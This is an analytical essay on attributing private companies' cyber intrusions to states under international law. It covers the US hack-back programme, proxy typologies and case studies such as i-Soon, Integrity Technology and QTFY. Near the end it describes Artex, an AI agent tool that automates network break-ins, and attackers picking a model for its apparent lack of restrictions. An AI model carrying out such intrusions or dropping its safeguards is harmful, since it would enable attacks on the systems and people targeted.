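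A company that joins signs a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, which may require it to put up a bond of at least $1 million. It can collect threat information from private clients and propose an operation. Two programme directors, one from each department, review every proposal and must give written approval and direction before the company acts. They cannot approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure people or to amount to a use of force. The company always acts "on behalf of and under the supervision of the Federal Government".

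These operations are acts of the United States even if the argument from delegation fails. A written direction to enter a particular server is an instruction under Article 8, and the directors' authority to approve or refuse each operation matches Schmitt and Watts' description of effective control. Article 5 probably applies as well, because the companies do law-enforcement work under a government contract. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) describes operations "under the direction, control, and authority of the U.S. Government", which is close to the wording of Article 8.

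The administration had a domestic reason to insist on controlling the companies, because the memorandum ties compliance with the American hacking statute to that control. The law firm briefing *White House Authorizes Private Sector to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations*, from Barnes & Thornburg, points out that there is no general right to hack back and that hacking outside the programme is still a federal crime. The 2017 bill would have removed the penalty and left the company to act for itself, whereas the memorandum keeps the penalty and makes the company part of a government operation. The government's control therefore protects the company under American law, but it is also B's best evidence against the United States.

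Whether an operation is lawful is a separate question from attribution. The United States would probably argue that quietly watching a criminal's server violates nobody's sovereignty, but that argument would be harder to make about destroying the server. It could call the operation a countermeasure against a host state that had ignored its warnings, but this would depend on the host state having a binding duty of due diligence, which the United States has declined to recognise. The host state's consent would resolve the sovereignty problem. The memorandum requires the programme to respect international obligations, but its public text does not make consent a condition.

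Firms in the programme also run some risk of hitting another government. The programme excludes only groups that are an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, a narrower exclusion than the one for state-directed hackers that Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations*. Officials are to assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, so a gang that sometimes works for a ministry would remain a permitted target.

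If a company discovers that it has gone beyond an approved operation, it must stop and report to the programme. That limits the damage, but under Articles 5 and 7 the United States would still be responsible for what the company did beyond its approval. The company may have to pay too. eSecurity Planet's *President Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Sector Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* notes that the memorandum grants no express immunity or indemnity, and that contracts and insurance may determine who bears the cost.

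### Why a company has no countermeasures of its own

A company cannot take a countermeasure, though supporters of hack-back sometimes describe it as one. Article 49 of the ILC Articles, which *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* quotes, lets "an injured State" take countermeasures, and only against a state responsible for a wrongful act.

The restriction makes sense because a countermeasure excuses a state's breach of an obligation it owes another state, and a private company has committed no such breach. The company has broken B's criminal law, and the law of countermeasures offers no defence to a criminal charge.

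A company can nevertheless carry out a countermeasure for a state that is entitled to take one. Schmitt and Watts see no bar to an injured state authorising the attacked company, or another company, to act on its behalf. Garrie and Reeves reach the same result through Article 5. The right still belongs to the state, so state A can use a company against state B only if B has already wronged A and A meets the usual conditions. The company's staff could still face prosecution in B unless they had immunity.

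A also answers for the company's mistakes. Nick Carr of Microsoft, quoted by eSecurity Planet, says attribution is his biggest concern about private offensive action against criminals, because people are regularly wrong about important incidents.

Garrie and Reeves underestimate how hard it can be to show that B wronged A. They write that a state "unquestionably" commits a wrongful act when it conducts hostile cyber operations against a corporation. But suppose B's spies copy an AI model from a developer in A, and A has the developer break in and delete the copy. On Schmitt and Watts' view of sovereignty, the theft might not have violated A's sovereignty, but the deletion would violate B's unless something excused it.

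Even if the theft was unlawful, deletion is hard to justify as a countermeasure, because it mainly removes A's need to persuade B to comply with the law. It also looks irreversible. A might answer that B had no right to the file and that the developer could send it back, but B is unlikely to be convinced.

### One deletion, six ways

The case of the stolen model is also a useful test of the whole argument. Suppose private thieves copy the weights of a developer's model, the file of numbers that makes the model work, and store them on a server in B. The developer, based in A, enters the server, deletes the file and leaves. The versions of this case differ only in A's role.

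| Version | Legal result | Likely reading in B | Where they part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer acts alone and illegally | The developer's act | A crime, perhaps with official help | Little, unless B already distrusts A |
| An agency tips it off | The developer's act | A's operation | Widely |
| An agency asks it to act | A's act | A's operation | Nowhere, once B can prove the request |
| A statute licenses it | Depends on the statute | A's policy | Widely, if the statute only lifts a penalty |
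| A minister claims the result | A's act only if A accepts the deletion as its own | A confession | Widely, if the minister only applauds |
| Officials knew and did nothing | The developer's act, though A may answer for its inaction | Complicity | On whether A did it or allowed it |

Claims about how other governments would interpret permitted hack-back are predictions, and the evidence for them is thin and mostly from Chinese sources. After the American memorandum, Global Times' *US cyberattack push risks fueling ‘privateer-style’ cyber piracy* (2026) quoted a Chinese expert who accused Washington of "a privateer-style model of cyber piracy". The expert was not an official, but the comparison suggests how easily outsiders can treat companies' operations as those of the government that permits them.

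When the developer acts alone, it commits a crime in both countries and A has done nothing. Google did something similar in 2009. According to Couzigou, its security staff entered the server of hackers who were after its source code and stopped the attack. B would probably start with a criminal investigation, but its suspicions would depend on what else A had been doing. In September 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, described Chinese companies in AI and other fields as legitimate targets for espionage. China's commerce ministry demanded an end to such spying (Xinhua, *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises*, 2026). If a file then vanished from a Chinese AI company's server, officials in Beijing would have an obvious reason to suspect the CIA, even if an American developer had acted alone.

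In the second version, an intelligence agency gives the developer only the server's address. That makes the intrusion easier, but the agency neither instructs nor controls the developer. B would need evidence of a request before it could treat the deletion as A's act, although B would probably see little difference between telling an angry company where its property is and asking the company to retrieve it. A message such as "we would be grateful if this file disappeared" might be enough evidence.

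If the agency actually asks for the deletion, the deletion is A's act, even without a contract or payment. Britain and the African Union could still disagree about whether it breaches international law, because they interpret sovereignty differently.

The licence matters most when officials have no other part in the deletion. If A's statute only creates a defence to prosecution, the intrusion remains the developer's act. If officials approve the deletion and direct it in writing, as in the American programme, the deletion is A's act. B may blame A in both cases, because A's parliament or president plainly wanted companies to do this.

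The American bill might not have protected this developer. The Hill's *Bipartisan bill would enable companies to defend themselves against cyberattacks* reported that it would let victims "retrieve or destroy stolen files". The bill does not protect the intentional destruction of information that does not belong to the victim, which implies that victims may sometimes destroy their own. But the company must still enter the computer to gather information that helps it identify the thieves, monitor them or stop an intrusion into its own network. Deleting a copy that the thieves have already moved abroad does none of these things. The bill also excludes intentional intrusive access to an intermediary's computer, so the defence would fail if the thieves had hidden the file on a hijacked machine.

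In the fifth version, A learns of the deletion only afterwards, and a minister comments on it. If the minister says "Our company has recovered what was stolen from it," that expresses approval but does not make the deletion A's act. Saying "This government stands behind the operation and accepts responsibility for it" probably does, if the minister speaks for the government and the adoption covers an act that is already over. B's newspapers would report the two statements in much the same way. A minister who wants credit for a private intrusion therefore risks a serious dispute over something the government had no part in.

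In the last version, A's officials learn of the plan a day in advance and let it go ahead. Garrie and Reeves suggest that a state's responsibility for omissions could make it answer for a company's response. That is right only if the omission is the state's own, so A would answer for failing to stop the developer, not for deleting the file. Even that claim is weak if the thieves lost only a stolen copy, because the duty of due diligence usually covers only serious harm. The claim would be much stronger if A's officials also knew that a hospital in B was unknowingly using the stolen copy to read its scans.

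## How research on cyber proxies describes ties between states and firms

Political scientists who study state-backed hacking usually place the tie between a state and a hacker on a scale. Lawyers need a cut-off, because legal consequences of responsibility, such as a duty to pay reparation, either apply or do not. But a minister in B can predict little from the cut-off alone. A's spies might equip one firm while A's police try to arrest the staff of another. Both firms may be private actors in law, but B has much more to fear from the first.

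In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Cybersecurity and Non-State Actors*, Egloff (2018) similarly criticizes his own field for dividing world politics into state and non-state actors, which he argues leaves out important actors in between.

### Maurer's three types

The most widely used classification comes from Maurer's *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018), which compares case studies from the United States, Iran, Syria, the former Soviet Union and China. He sorts states' dealings with hackers into delegation, orchestration and sanctioning.

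Maurer uses "delegation" to describe a state giving certain tasks to a proxy over which it has effective control, according to a review on the national security site Lawfare. His main example is the United States, whose security contractors work under government contracts and supervision.

In orchestration, the state gives money or logistical help to a group that shares its ideology and goals. Maurer's evidence comes from Iran and Syria. It includes a 2016 American indictment of employees of two Iranian companies over attacks on banks' websites, and the Syrian Electronic Army's hacking of Western news organisations in support of the Assad government.

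Sanctioning here means allowing, not punishing. The state makes the proxy's activity possible by ignoring it. Maurer takes his cases from the former Soviet Union, including the 2007 attacks that overwhelmed Estonian websites after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial.

There is less evidence for looser ties. Contracts leave written records, but much of what outsiders know about orchestration comes from indictments, which are one government's accusations. Researchers have to infer sanctioning from a government's failure to act. In the Estonian case, Russia gave no legal assistance, although its treaty with Estonia provided for it. In *Cybersecurity and the Age of Privateering*, Egloff (2015) treats this as a sign of tacit support but says that Russian government involvement remains unproven.

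A country can also move from one type to another. Maurer describes how China tightened its hold on hackers it had once mostly tolerated.

Maurer's types correspond only roughly to the legal rules. Delegation resembles the conduct covered by Article 8, but Maurer classifies whole relationships, while Article 8 applies to particular operations. Orchestration will usually not be enough to attribute a company's intrusion to the state, just as American support for the contras was not enough to attribute their acts to the United States. Sanctioning matters in law mainly because it may be a failure of due diligence.

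### Healey's ten steps

Jason Healey, then at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, proposed a finer scale for policymakers. In *Beyond Attribution*, Healey (2012) criticizes "attribution fixation", the belief that analysts cannot say which nation was behind an attack until forensics has identified the machines. He thinks knowing whom to blame can matter more to a government than knowing who carried out the attack. As is usual in a policy brief, he argues for a set of categories but does not test them on a large sample of attacks.

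The table lists his ten steps. The legal results are not Healey's but follow from the ILC Articles and the duty of due diligence.

| Step | What the home state does | Likely legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Helps to stop the attack | Private act |
| Prohibited but inadequate | Cooperates but cannot stop it | Private act |
| Ignored | Knows about it and refuses to act | Private act, perhaps with a failure of due diligence |
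| Encouraged | Encourages attackers as a matter of policy | Private act, perhaps with a failure of due diligence |
| Shaped | Gives the attackers some support | Private act, though the support may itself be unlawful |
| Coordinated | Suggests details of the operation | Usually a private act |
| Ordered | Directs a proxy to attack | The state's act |
| Rogue-conducted | Loses control of part of its own cyber forces, which attack | The state's act if they used their official position |
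| Executed | Attacks with its own forces | The state's act |
| Integrated | Attacks with its own forces and proxies together | The state's act, at least for its own forces' part |

The legal cut-off normally falls between "coordinated" and "ordered", because coordination involves suggestions rather than instructions. A court that applied the overall control test might also treat some coordinated attacks as acts of the state.

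Analysts often use a different threshold from the law when they link a cyber operation to a state. *Cyber red flags*, from the European think tank interface, counts every operation from "encouraged" to "integrated" as state-backed. The law would usually attribute encouraged, shaped and coordinated attacks to the attackers alone. In these three categories, another government is most likely to blame the home state without having a legal case.

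Healey's own proposal goes further and would hold nations responsible for major attacks from their territory or by their citizens. Taken literally, this would include a government that tried and failed to stop an attack. The International Law Commission rejected a rule of that kind for attribution, but Healey is proposing policy, not law.

### Privateers and trading companies

Egloff uses naval history to describe actors that fall between state forces and independent criminals. His thesis draws on primary and secondary sources on British seafaring in the late 16th, late 17th and mid-19th centuries, then applies the comparison to recent cases, including the 2009 attack on Google and the 2014 hack of Sony. He ranks actors by how closely they work with state organs. Navies correspond to military cyber units, and pirates to independent criminals. Privateers and chartered trading companies rank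 between the two. He compares privateers with patriotic hackers and some criminal groups, and chartered companies with large technology and telecom companies such as Google, Apple and Huawei.

Unlike a licensed raider, a trading company was organised rather like a state and had its own foreign policy, though it worked closely with its home state. As Egloff describes, the English East India Company presented itself to India's Mughal rulers as a mere merchant, but claimed to the English that it was sovereign over their countrymen in the East Indies.

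Modern firms also have reason to describe their ties to their home government differently to different audiences. When Google found intruders in its network, it asked the State Department and the National Security Agency for help, which Egloff compares with the East India Company calling on the Royal Navy. But companies that sell abroad have to persuade foreign customers that they are independent of their government. In 2016 Apple fought the FBI in court over access to a dead terrorist's phone. A firm can therefore work with its government on one matter and oppose it on another, so B learns little about a particular intrusion from knowing that A's agencies have helped the firm before.

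Outsiders have also been quick to assign blame by nationality. When English pirates attacked ships in Indian waters, local rulers associated them with the East India Company, which then had to ask the Royal Navy for protection. Whether a raider counted as legitimate or as a pirate could also depend on politics. According to Egloff, those in power in England cared little about Captain Kidd's attack on a ship called the Quedah Merchant until the Company suffered for it, and then they declared it piracy. He thinks attackers and defenders still argue this way over how close a hacker is to a state, because both have something to gain from the answer.

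The comparison with trading companies is weaker than the one with privateers. Egloff says there is arguably no direct modern equivalent of a trading company, and that global firms are less attached to their home countries. He also notes that raiders at sea risked capture or death, while hackers can work from a distance, perhaps under their home state's protection. Most importantly for attribution, the old companies had the right to raise armies and declare war, which Google and Apple do not. Those are governmental powers on any view, so Article 5 would have covered their use. The comparison therefore does more to explain why foreigners might treat a company as part of its home state than to show that they would be legally right.

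### Why states use proxies

Maurer (2018), in *Cyber Proxies and Their Implications for Liberal Democracies*, writes that more than 30 countries were pursuing offensive cyber capabilities by 2018 and relied on hackers outside their intelligence services. Mannan (2020), in *Projecting Power*, a review of Maurer's book, writes that states use proxies, cyber or otherwise, to escape the application of international law, to hide who is to blame, and to fight when the public has no appetite for an ordinary military operation.

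Governments also use companies for reasons of skill and cost. Finding an unknown flaw in widely used software takes expensive specialists, and a government can buy the result from a company more quickly than it can train its own staff. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *A Case for Cyber Privateering* argues that private firms can offer better pay, raise private capital and adopt new technology faster. The English state once made a similar bargain with the East India Company, which gave the state access to capital it could not otherwise have raised.

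A government can hire contractors for these reasons without necessarily hiding them. La Rue (2022), in *Outsourcing the Cyber Kill Chain*, argues that US Cyber Command should contract out operations, partly because he thinks contracts minimize the risk of losing control. The remaining risks he lists include making the use of proxies normal and enlarging the market for advanced hacking. A government that buys skill openly, under a contract that gives it control, gives up most of the deniability.

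### Whether deniability still pays

Justin Canfil argued in 2022 that using proxies for deniability in cyberspace may no longer be worthwhile for states. This is plausible if victims blame the sponsor anyway, because the sponsor is then using a less reliable agent and gaining little deniability. His earlier article, *Honing Cyber Attribution*, sets out when states are likely to delegate attacks, partly to help analysts correct false positives in technical attribution. Such errors also matter to the later argument, because a victim that always blames the suspected sponsor will sometimes be wrong.

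Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash (2026) provide the most detailed recent evidence in *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account*, a Chatham House study of Russian proxies in the war on Ukraine. They reviewed the literature, interviewed legal, cyber and Russia experts, and held an expert roundtable in November 2025. They conclude that proxies still help Russia by making attribution harder and sanctions easier to evade, and that high legal thresholds often let Russia avoid responsibility.

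The two positions are easier to reconcile if one considers courts and foreign governments separately. Using a proxy still makes it harder to prove a case against the state in court. It offers less protection against a foreign government's response, because that government can rely on intelligence and does not have to meet a legal standard. Even the protection in court may be less useful than it seems, since no state has yet brought an international case over a cyber operation.

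Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan warned in 2016 that states can lose control of cyber proxies, which may use their skills for their own ends or escalate a crisis. They reasoned mainly from the general problem that an agent can have different aims from its principal. Egloff's historical work provides examples, including Walter Raleigh, who kept looting after England and Spain had made peace. James I eventually had him executed.

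A more recent example is the 2017 American indictment of two Russian intelligence officers and two criminal hackers over the theft of Yahoo accounts. Egloff calls their arrangement "a modern-day privateering setup". Prosecutors said that one of the hackers also searched users' emails for gift card numbers. This was minor compared with spying on foreign officials, but it shows how a criminal given access to many mailboxes by intelligence officers can use it for his own gain.

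States can find it hard to stop using proxies once people depend on the income. Privateering created investors, specialised ships and sailors who knew no other trade, and Egloff expects similar difficulty where states rely on criminal hackers. Large trading nations also have more to lose from retaliation. Britain supported the abolition of privateering in 1856 partly because its merchant shipping had grown so large, and in *Cyber Privateering* Egloff advises American policymakers to take that reasoning seriously. The Irregular Warfare Initiative article replies that America's rivals now depend on computer networks just as much. Even if that is true, each side has networks the other can attack, and companies caught between them remain exposed.

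### Holding proxies and their sponsors to account

Hakmeh and colleagues find that Ukraine and its allies have won many small victories over Russian proxies without seriously weakening them as a whole. Prosecutors have named suspects, governments have imposed sanctions, and police have taken down the systems of groups such as the ransomware business LockBit. There is some evidence that ransomware attacks fell after operations against the infrastructure and finances behind them. But many groups soon regrouped under new names, and their hosting companies, payment processors and cryptocurrency exchanges largely survived.

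The study attributes this partly to poor coordination. Agencies work under different mandates, sanctions often run separately from prosecutions, and proxies exploit the gaps. It recommends combining prosecutions with joint sanctions on infrastructure providers and repeated operations to disrupt the groups. These measures would involve at least the United States, Britain, the EU, Australia, Canada and Japan.

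Egloff's history offers some support for targeting the suppliers. The states that joined the 1856 declaration closed their ports to privateers, who then had few places to sell what they had captured. Criminal hackers rely on hosting companies and cryptocurrency exchanges in a similar way, though exchanges are much easier to replace than ports.

Chatham House reports that some have called for a lower threshold for attributing hackers' acts to the states that sponsor them, sometimes called "soft control". It expects this change to take years, because states that benefit from the present rules would resist it. It prefers to hold states responsible for harbouring or inciting hackers, and suggests learning from the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that publicly lists countries with weak controls on financial crime. Such a listing would put pressure on the home state without requiring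 anyone to prove who ordered a particular intrusion.

The study is limited mainly to Russian proxies from 2022 to 2024 and relies on publicly reported operations. The study notes that public evidence often shows shared aims rather than direct orders. Its findings also apply less well to an established company, which has offices, bank accounts and foreign customers and so cannot dissolve and return under another name as quickly as a hacker collective can. Sanctions and prosecutions would therefore probably hurt the company more.

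### Whether an ordinary company can be a proxy

Whether such a company counts as a proxy depends on the definition. Maurer starts from the broad idea of one actor acting for another. Hakmeh and colleagues require malicious cyber operations but accept alignment with a state as a sufficient tie. Their typology therefore includes commercial hosting and VPN providers that knowingly serve hackers, even if these firms have no direct relationship with the Russian government. This stretches the term rather far, because a provider that would serve any paying criminal is not really acting for Russia.

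The same study covers Microsoft and Starlink, which gave Ukraine defensive help, separately from malicious proxies, on the grounds that their role is significantly different. The difference is real, but it means that calling a company a proxy requires judging whether its work is malicious, and governments on opposite sides of a conflict will often disagree about that.

The study also doesn't count infrastructure as a proxy when a state coerces its operators or hackers secretly exploit it. By the same logic, the American companies that the government legally compelled to hand over foreigners' data under the PRISM surveillance programme would not be proxies.

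A company can have customers and shareholders and still be a state's proxy, since hired contractors have them too. But these give a company interests that can conflict with its government's, and foreign customers give it a good reason to refuse an illegal request. The word "proxy" therefore describes a company's role in a particular operation better than it describes the company. A firm may act for its home state's intelligence service in one network and for a bank in the next. Another government that calls the firm a proxy in both cases is assuming that it acted for the state each time, which that government would have to show.

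### Three firms on the scales

In the simplest case, state A's intelligence service hires a contractor to break into a ministry in state B. This counts as delegation on Maurer's scale and as "ordered" on Healey's. If B can prove that A ordered the intrusion, it has a legal basis for blaming A.

A security firm that hunts hackers for private clients is harder to classify. A's ministers praise such firms, and A's intelligence service regularly gives this firm information about foreign hackers, but nobody in government asks it to break into computers. When the firm breaks into a server in B, Maurer would probably call the relationship orchestration, because the state is helping a firm whose goals it shares. Healey would call the intrusion "shaped", or "encouraged" if the firm had received only praise. Legally, the intrusion is the firm's own act. B would probably still blame A, with some reason,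 because A made the intrusion more likely.

The third firm is a large cloud company with shareholders, millions of customers and a contract to store data for A's defence ministry. Its engineers enter a server in B to recover a customer's stolen files, and A's government learns of it only afterwards. If A's police investigate and help B to stop further intrusions, the case is "prohibited" on Healey's scale and fits none of Maurer's types. If A knows that the intrusions are continuing and does nothing, the case becomes "ignored", which Maurer would call sanctioning. The engineers' acts are still the company's own, although A may have failed in its due diligence.

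B could easily place the cloud company too far along the scale by treating the defence contract as support for the intrusion. Healey's steps describe what a government did about a particular attack, so a contract to store data should not count unless it helped the engineers to get in. B's analysts would have to find out what the contract paid for, which A's defence ministry may regard as secret. AI labs with government customers raise the same difficulty.

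## How governments have blamed states for companies' intrusions

Governments that blame another state for a company's intrusion rarely have to convince a judge. They decide for themselves how much evidence they need and how much to publish, and they often make stronger public claims about a firm's ties to its government than the evidence they release supports.

### What an accuser has to prove

The burden of proof determines which side must prove a fact, and the standard of proof determines how convincingly. In an international court, the burden normally falls on the state making the claim, so B would have to prove that A instructed or controlled the firm.

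The International Court of Justice can be strict even when the charge is far less grave than genocide, though the standard of proof is less settled in such cases. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the United States argued that Iran had laid a mine that damaged an American warship. Other mines moored in the same area had serial numbers that matched those on known Iranian mines, much as malware from one intrusion can match malware from another. The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and ruled against the United States on this point.

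Outside court, the accusing state assesses its own evidence. Brian Egan, the State Department lawyer, said in a 2016 speech that under international law a state must act reasonably when it attributes a cyber operation but need not be certain. The Dutch government said in 2019 that there is no fixed standard of proof, and that the proof needed depends on how serious the wrong is and what countermeasures the state intends to take.

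Britain, France, Germany and the United States all deny that international law obliges a state to publish the evidence behind an accusation. But the UN's group of government experts wrote in 2015 that accusations of wrongful acts brought against states "should be substantiated", and a later group repeated this in 2021. The two positions are narrowly compatible, because "should" expresses an expectation rather than a duty, and an accuser can substantiate a charge privately by showing its evidence to the accused state or to allies.

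Governments with large intelligence services benefit most from being free to withhold evidence. If B reveals that it has been reading a contractor's messages, the contractor will change its passwords. B can also accuse A sooner if it does not have to clear secret material for release. A duty to publish would help the accused, because the accuser would have to either expose its methods or let the accused dismiss the charge as unproven. Russia, which other governments often accuse, wants such a duty. The proposal has some merit despite Russia's self-interest, because without published evidence a small country that lacks its own investigators can only choose whom to trust.

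The United States publishes more detail than most accusers because it often uses its criminal courts. Its indictments and affidavits contain names, dates and prices. But a grand jury can indict someone on only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds for belief, and a judge can let the FBI seize a website on the same standard. The defence takes no part at either stage. Prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt at a trial, but a trial is unlikely while the defendants stay in China.

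### Chengdu 404

In September 2020 American prosecutors announced charges against three managers of Chengdu 404, a Chinese security company, over intrusions at more than 100 companies and other organisations. The alleged victims included software makers, universities and foreign governments. The managers also allegedly used ransomware against an anti-poverty charity, and it is hard to see why an intelligence service would have ordered that attack.

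According to the prosecutors, one of the managers told an associate that he was very close to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, and that it would protect him "unless something very big happens". This conversation was the main evidence of a tie to the state. The prosecutors charged no Chinese official and described no order to carry out the intrusions. Jeffrey Rosen, then Deputy Attorney General, accused the Chinese authorities of making their country safe for criminals who hack foreigners and steal things useful to China.

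That is an accusation that China tolerated the intrusions. If it is true, China may have failed in its due diligence, but that would not make the intrusions acts of the Chinese state. The conversation is only modest evidence of tolerance, because a hacker may exaggerate his connections to impress a colleague. It is better evidence that he felt safe than that anyone in the ministry had promised him safety.

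### i-Soon's two kinds of hacking

American prosecutors had much more evidence about i-Soon, a Shanghai hacking company whose internal files were leaked online in February 2024. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals, including hackers for hire, police officers and i-Soon employees (Tucker and Kang, 2025, *12 Chinese hackers and officials charged by U.S. prosecutors*). Ten of the 12 were defendants in the i-Soon case, and the Justice Department alleged that two of those ten were officials of the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which runs China's police.

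The Justice Department said in the indictment that i-Soon had worked with at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and the MPS across China. i-Soon charged them the equivalent of roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and more to analyze the contents. Sometimes a ministry asked for the intrusion. At other times i-Soon chose the victim, broke in, and then sold or tried to sell the stolen data to different bureaus.

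If the allegations are true, the requested intrusions are acts of China. An MPS officer who asks i-Soon to get into a particular inbox has given an instruction, which is enough under Article 8. B would still need evidence of the request for each intrusion it complained about, such as a message or testimony from someone who received it. A paid invoice is weaker evidence, because i-Soon also sent invoices for data that nobody had requested.

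Since the MPS is a police ministry, some of the intrusions it requested are also easier to call unlawful. The Justice Department said the Chinese services had used hackers to suppress dissent around the world. If police officers in China have a company search a dissident's inbox on a server in the United States, they are doing police work on American territory without consent. The legality of ordinary espionage, such as stealing a foreign ministry's emails for the MSS, is disputed.

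The intrusions that i-Soon carried out on its own initiative fail the effective control test. When its staff broke in, no official had chosen the victim, approved the plan or kept the power to stop it. Any payment came afterwards, and buying stolen data does not amount to directing the theft. Nor does it amount to adoption, because a bureau that quietly buys data has not clearly accepted the intrusion as the state's own.

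These intrusions probably do not meet even the overall control test, because many separate purchases do not amount to planning or coordination. According to the indictment, some of the 43 bureaus operated independently of each other, which makes them look more like customers than a headquarters.

The cases in between are harder. Suppose a bureau tells i-Soon that it will pay $50,000 for any inbox at a certain foreign ministry. That is probably an instruction, because the bureau has named the victim and offered a reward, and a company that accepts is doing what the bureau asked. This holds even though the bureau has not named an inbox or ordered anyone to start. If the bureau says only that it is interested in foreign ministries, i-Soon is still choosing its own targets.

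China could nevertheless be responsible for failing to stop the intrusions that i-Soon carried out on its own initiative. The state's knowledge is often the hardest part of a due diligence claim to prove, but here a state organ bought the stolen data. After a few purchases, China could hardly claim it did not know what the company was doing. An injured state would still have to show serious harm, which may be difficult if i-Soon only copied emails. If the United States brought the claim, it would also be relying on a duty that it has declined to recognise.

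In public, prosecutors did not always distinguish between hacking the ministries directed and hacking i-Soon began on its own. New York prosecutors said that i-Soon had hacked "at the direction of, and in close coordination with" the two ministries, which does not fit the second kind. Sue Bai, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, spoke of Chinese agents "directing and fostering" attacks. "Fostering" fairly describes what a regular buyer does, but it is not a ground for attributing the hacking to the state.

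### Integrity Technology

In September 2024 the FBI took over a botnet that Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing security company, had built from more than 260,000 hijacked cameras, routers and other devices. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said the company's chairman had publicly admitted to gathering intelligence for Chinese security agencies. The US Treasury sanctioned the company in January 2025, and the company said the sanctions had no factual basis.

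On 8 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized two of the company's tools. Microscan searched networks for weaknesses, and FishHub helped hackers send deceptive emails and then control victims' machines. The targets included an American power company, Japanese and Polish airports and about 20 Taiwanese universities. *International coalition seizes tools used by cyber firm behind Flax Typhoon* (Greig, 2026) reports that agencies from Australia, Japan, Britain, Spain, New Zealand and Canada contributed to a 58-page advisory. Support from several governments makes the technical findings more credible, although allies often rely on the same American intelligence.

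Descriptions of the company's tie to the Chinese government varied in strength. The Justice Department called the hackers state-sponsored in its headline, as did some of the officials quoted below it, but it summarized the company's tie to the state by saying that the company "has contracts with the PRC government". John Eisenberg, who oversees national security prosecutions, spoke of China "or its proxies". Greig wrote that the MSS had hired the company to assist in attacks. Riddle and Tucker (2026), in *The FBI has seized tools used by Chinese hackers for cyber operations*, reported that the FBI considers the company to be the hacking group that Microsoft named Flax Typhoon in 2023.

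These statements support different legal conclusions. A government contract could be for anything, including training. If the MSS hired the company to help with attacks on named targets, those attacks are China's acts. The technical attribution linking the company to Flax Typhoon identifies the hackers' employer but doesn't show who chose the targets.

Integrity Technology seems to have both carried out intrusions and supplied others with the means to do so. According to court documents, people working for the company used the tools themselves. Brett Leatherman of the FBI said that it had also provided capabilities to "China-linked threat actors". When intelligence officers use a tool they have bought, the intrusion is the act of a state organ, whether or not the company is independent. When the company's own staff use it, attributing the intrusion to the state requires that the state instructed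 or controlled them.

Investigators found that the hackers had sometimes made stolen emails accessible only from internet addresses in Xiamen, a Chinese port city opposite Taiwan. This suggests that the data had a particular customer there, but the addresses do not show whether that customer was in the military.

### QTFY and Artex

In August 2026, the FBI disabled two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. The Justice Department (2026) said that a group called QTFY had created and operated both, and that Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, a Chinese company founded in 2018, employed the group. QScan looked for vulnerable devices and infected them. QTRouter then passed the hackers' traffic through such devices, so an attack could seem to come from the victim's neighbourhood. The victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate.

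It is less clear who carried out each break-in. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026) summarises an FBI affidavit, according to which the platform's main users were the MSS and China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army. The FBI also said that the group had customers outside the Chinese government, but did not name them. Xinjiuwei therefore did not necessarily carry out every intrusion made through the platform it built and ran, and an intrusion through the platform is not automatically China's act.

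gHale (2026), in *China-Linked Hacking Group Targets Critical Infrastructure*, sets out the ties that American agencies described in their guidance. Xinjiuwei did business with MSS units and with larger private security companies. Some of the group's members had served in the Chinese military and used their contacts to win contracts and subcontracts for targeting critical infrastructure. The group also bought and sold access to victims' networks in a freelance market.

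The subcontracts matter because an instruction can pass through several companies. If an MSS unit asks a large firm to enter a power company's network, and the firm gives the job to Xinjiuwei, the intrusion can still be traced to the ministry's request. But B would need evidence from each step, and the large firm might have added targets of its own. Access that the group bought or sold as a freelancer is closer to the intrusions i-Soon chose for itself.

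The Chinese foreign ministry replied that the American statement "lacks evidence", as Feng (2026) reports in *China rejects US cyber smear*. The spokesman, Lin Jian, accused the United States in turn of hacking China's critical infrastructure. The complaint about evidence goes too far, since the FBI had published an affidavit with domain names and a company's name. It is stronger against the term "state-sponsored", because the department did not say in its announcement which intrusions Chinese officials had requested.

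Artex is an AI tool, not a company. It is used to test and break into networks, and its AI agents carry out steps that used to need a person. An account called Autumn-27 released the code in August 2026, and press reports identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that Li denied responsibility for other people's crimes and took the code down in October. By then copies were circulating. The FBI said that someone was selling a commercial version and warned that both criminals and states were using the tool.

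In December 2026, American officials told *The New York Times* that hackers tied to China had most likely used Artex to break into CIA and FBI systems. Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, adds that officials had become more confident since November and that the significance of the breaches was unclear. The officials accuse whoever used the tool. Neither Constantin nor AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) names any company that officials hold responsible or gives evidence that Beijing ordered the break-ins.

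Even if the officials are right, this is not yet a case about a company's intrusion. If the hackers are MSS officers, the breaches are China's acts in the ordinary way. If they are contractors, the questions about i-Soon apply here too. In either case, Li would be no more responsible than anyone else who wrote a widely copied hacking tool. The fact that Li is Chinese is weak evidence of who used the tool, and so is the choice of AI model. Artex works with both American and Chinese models, and according to the FBI, attackers mostly choose a DeepSeek model for its low price, capability and apparent lack of restrictions.

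### Russia's accusation against Apple

Foreign governments have also accused American companies, usually of helping American agencies to spy rather than of breaking in themselves. On 1 June 2023 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, said that American intelligence had infected several thousand iPhones. It said the phones belonged to Russians and to users of SIM cards registered to foreign embassies in Russia, including those of China, Israel and several NATO members. The FSB claimed the operation showed that Apple worked closely with the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying.

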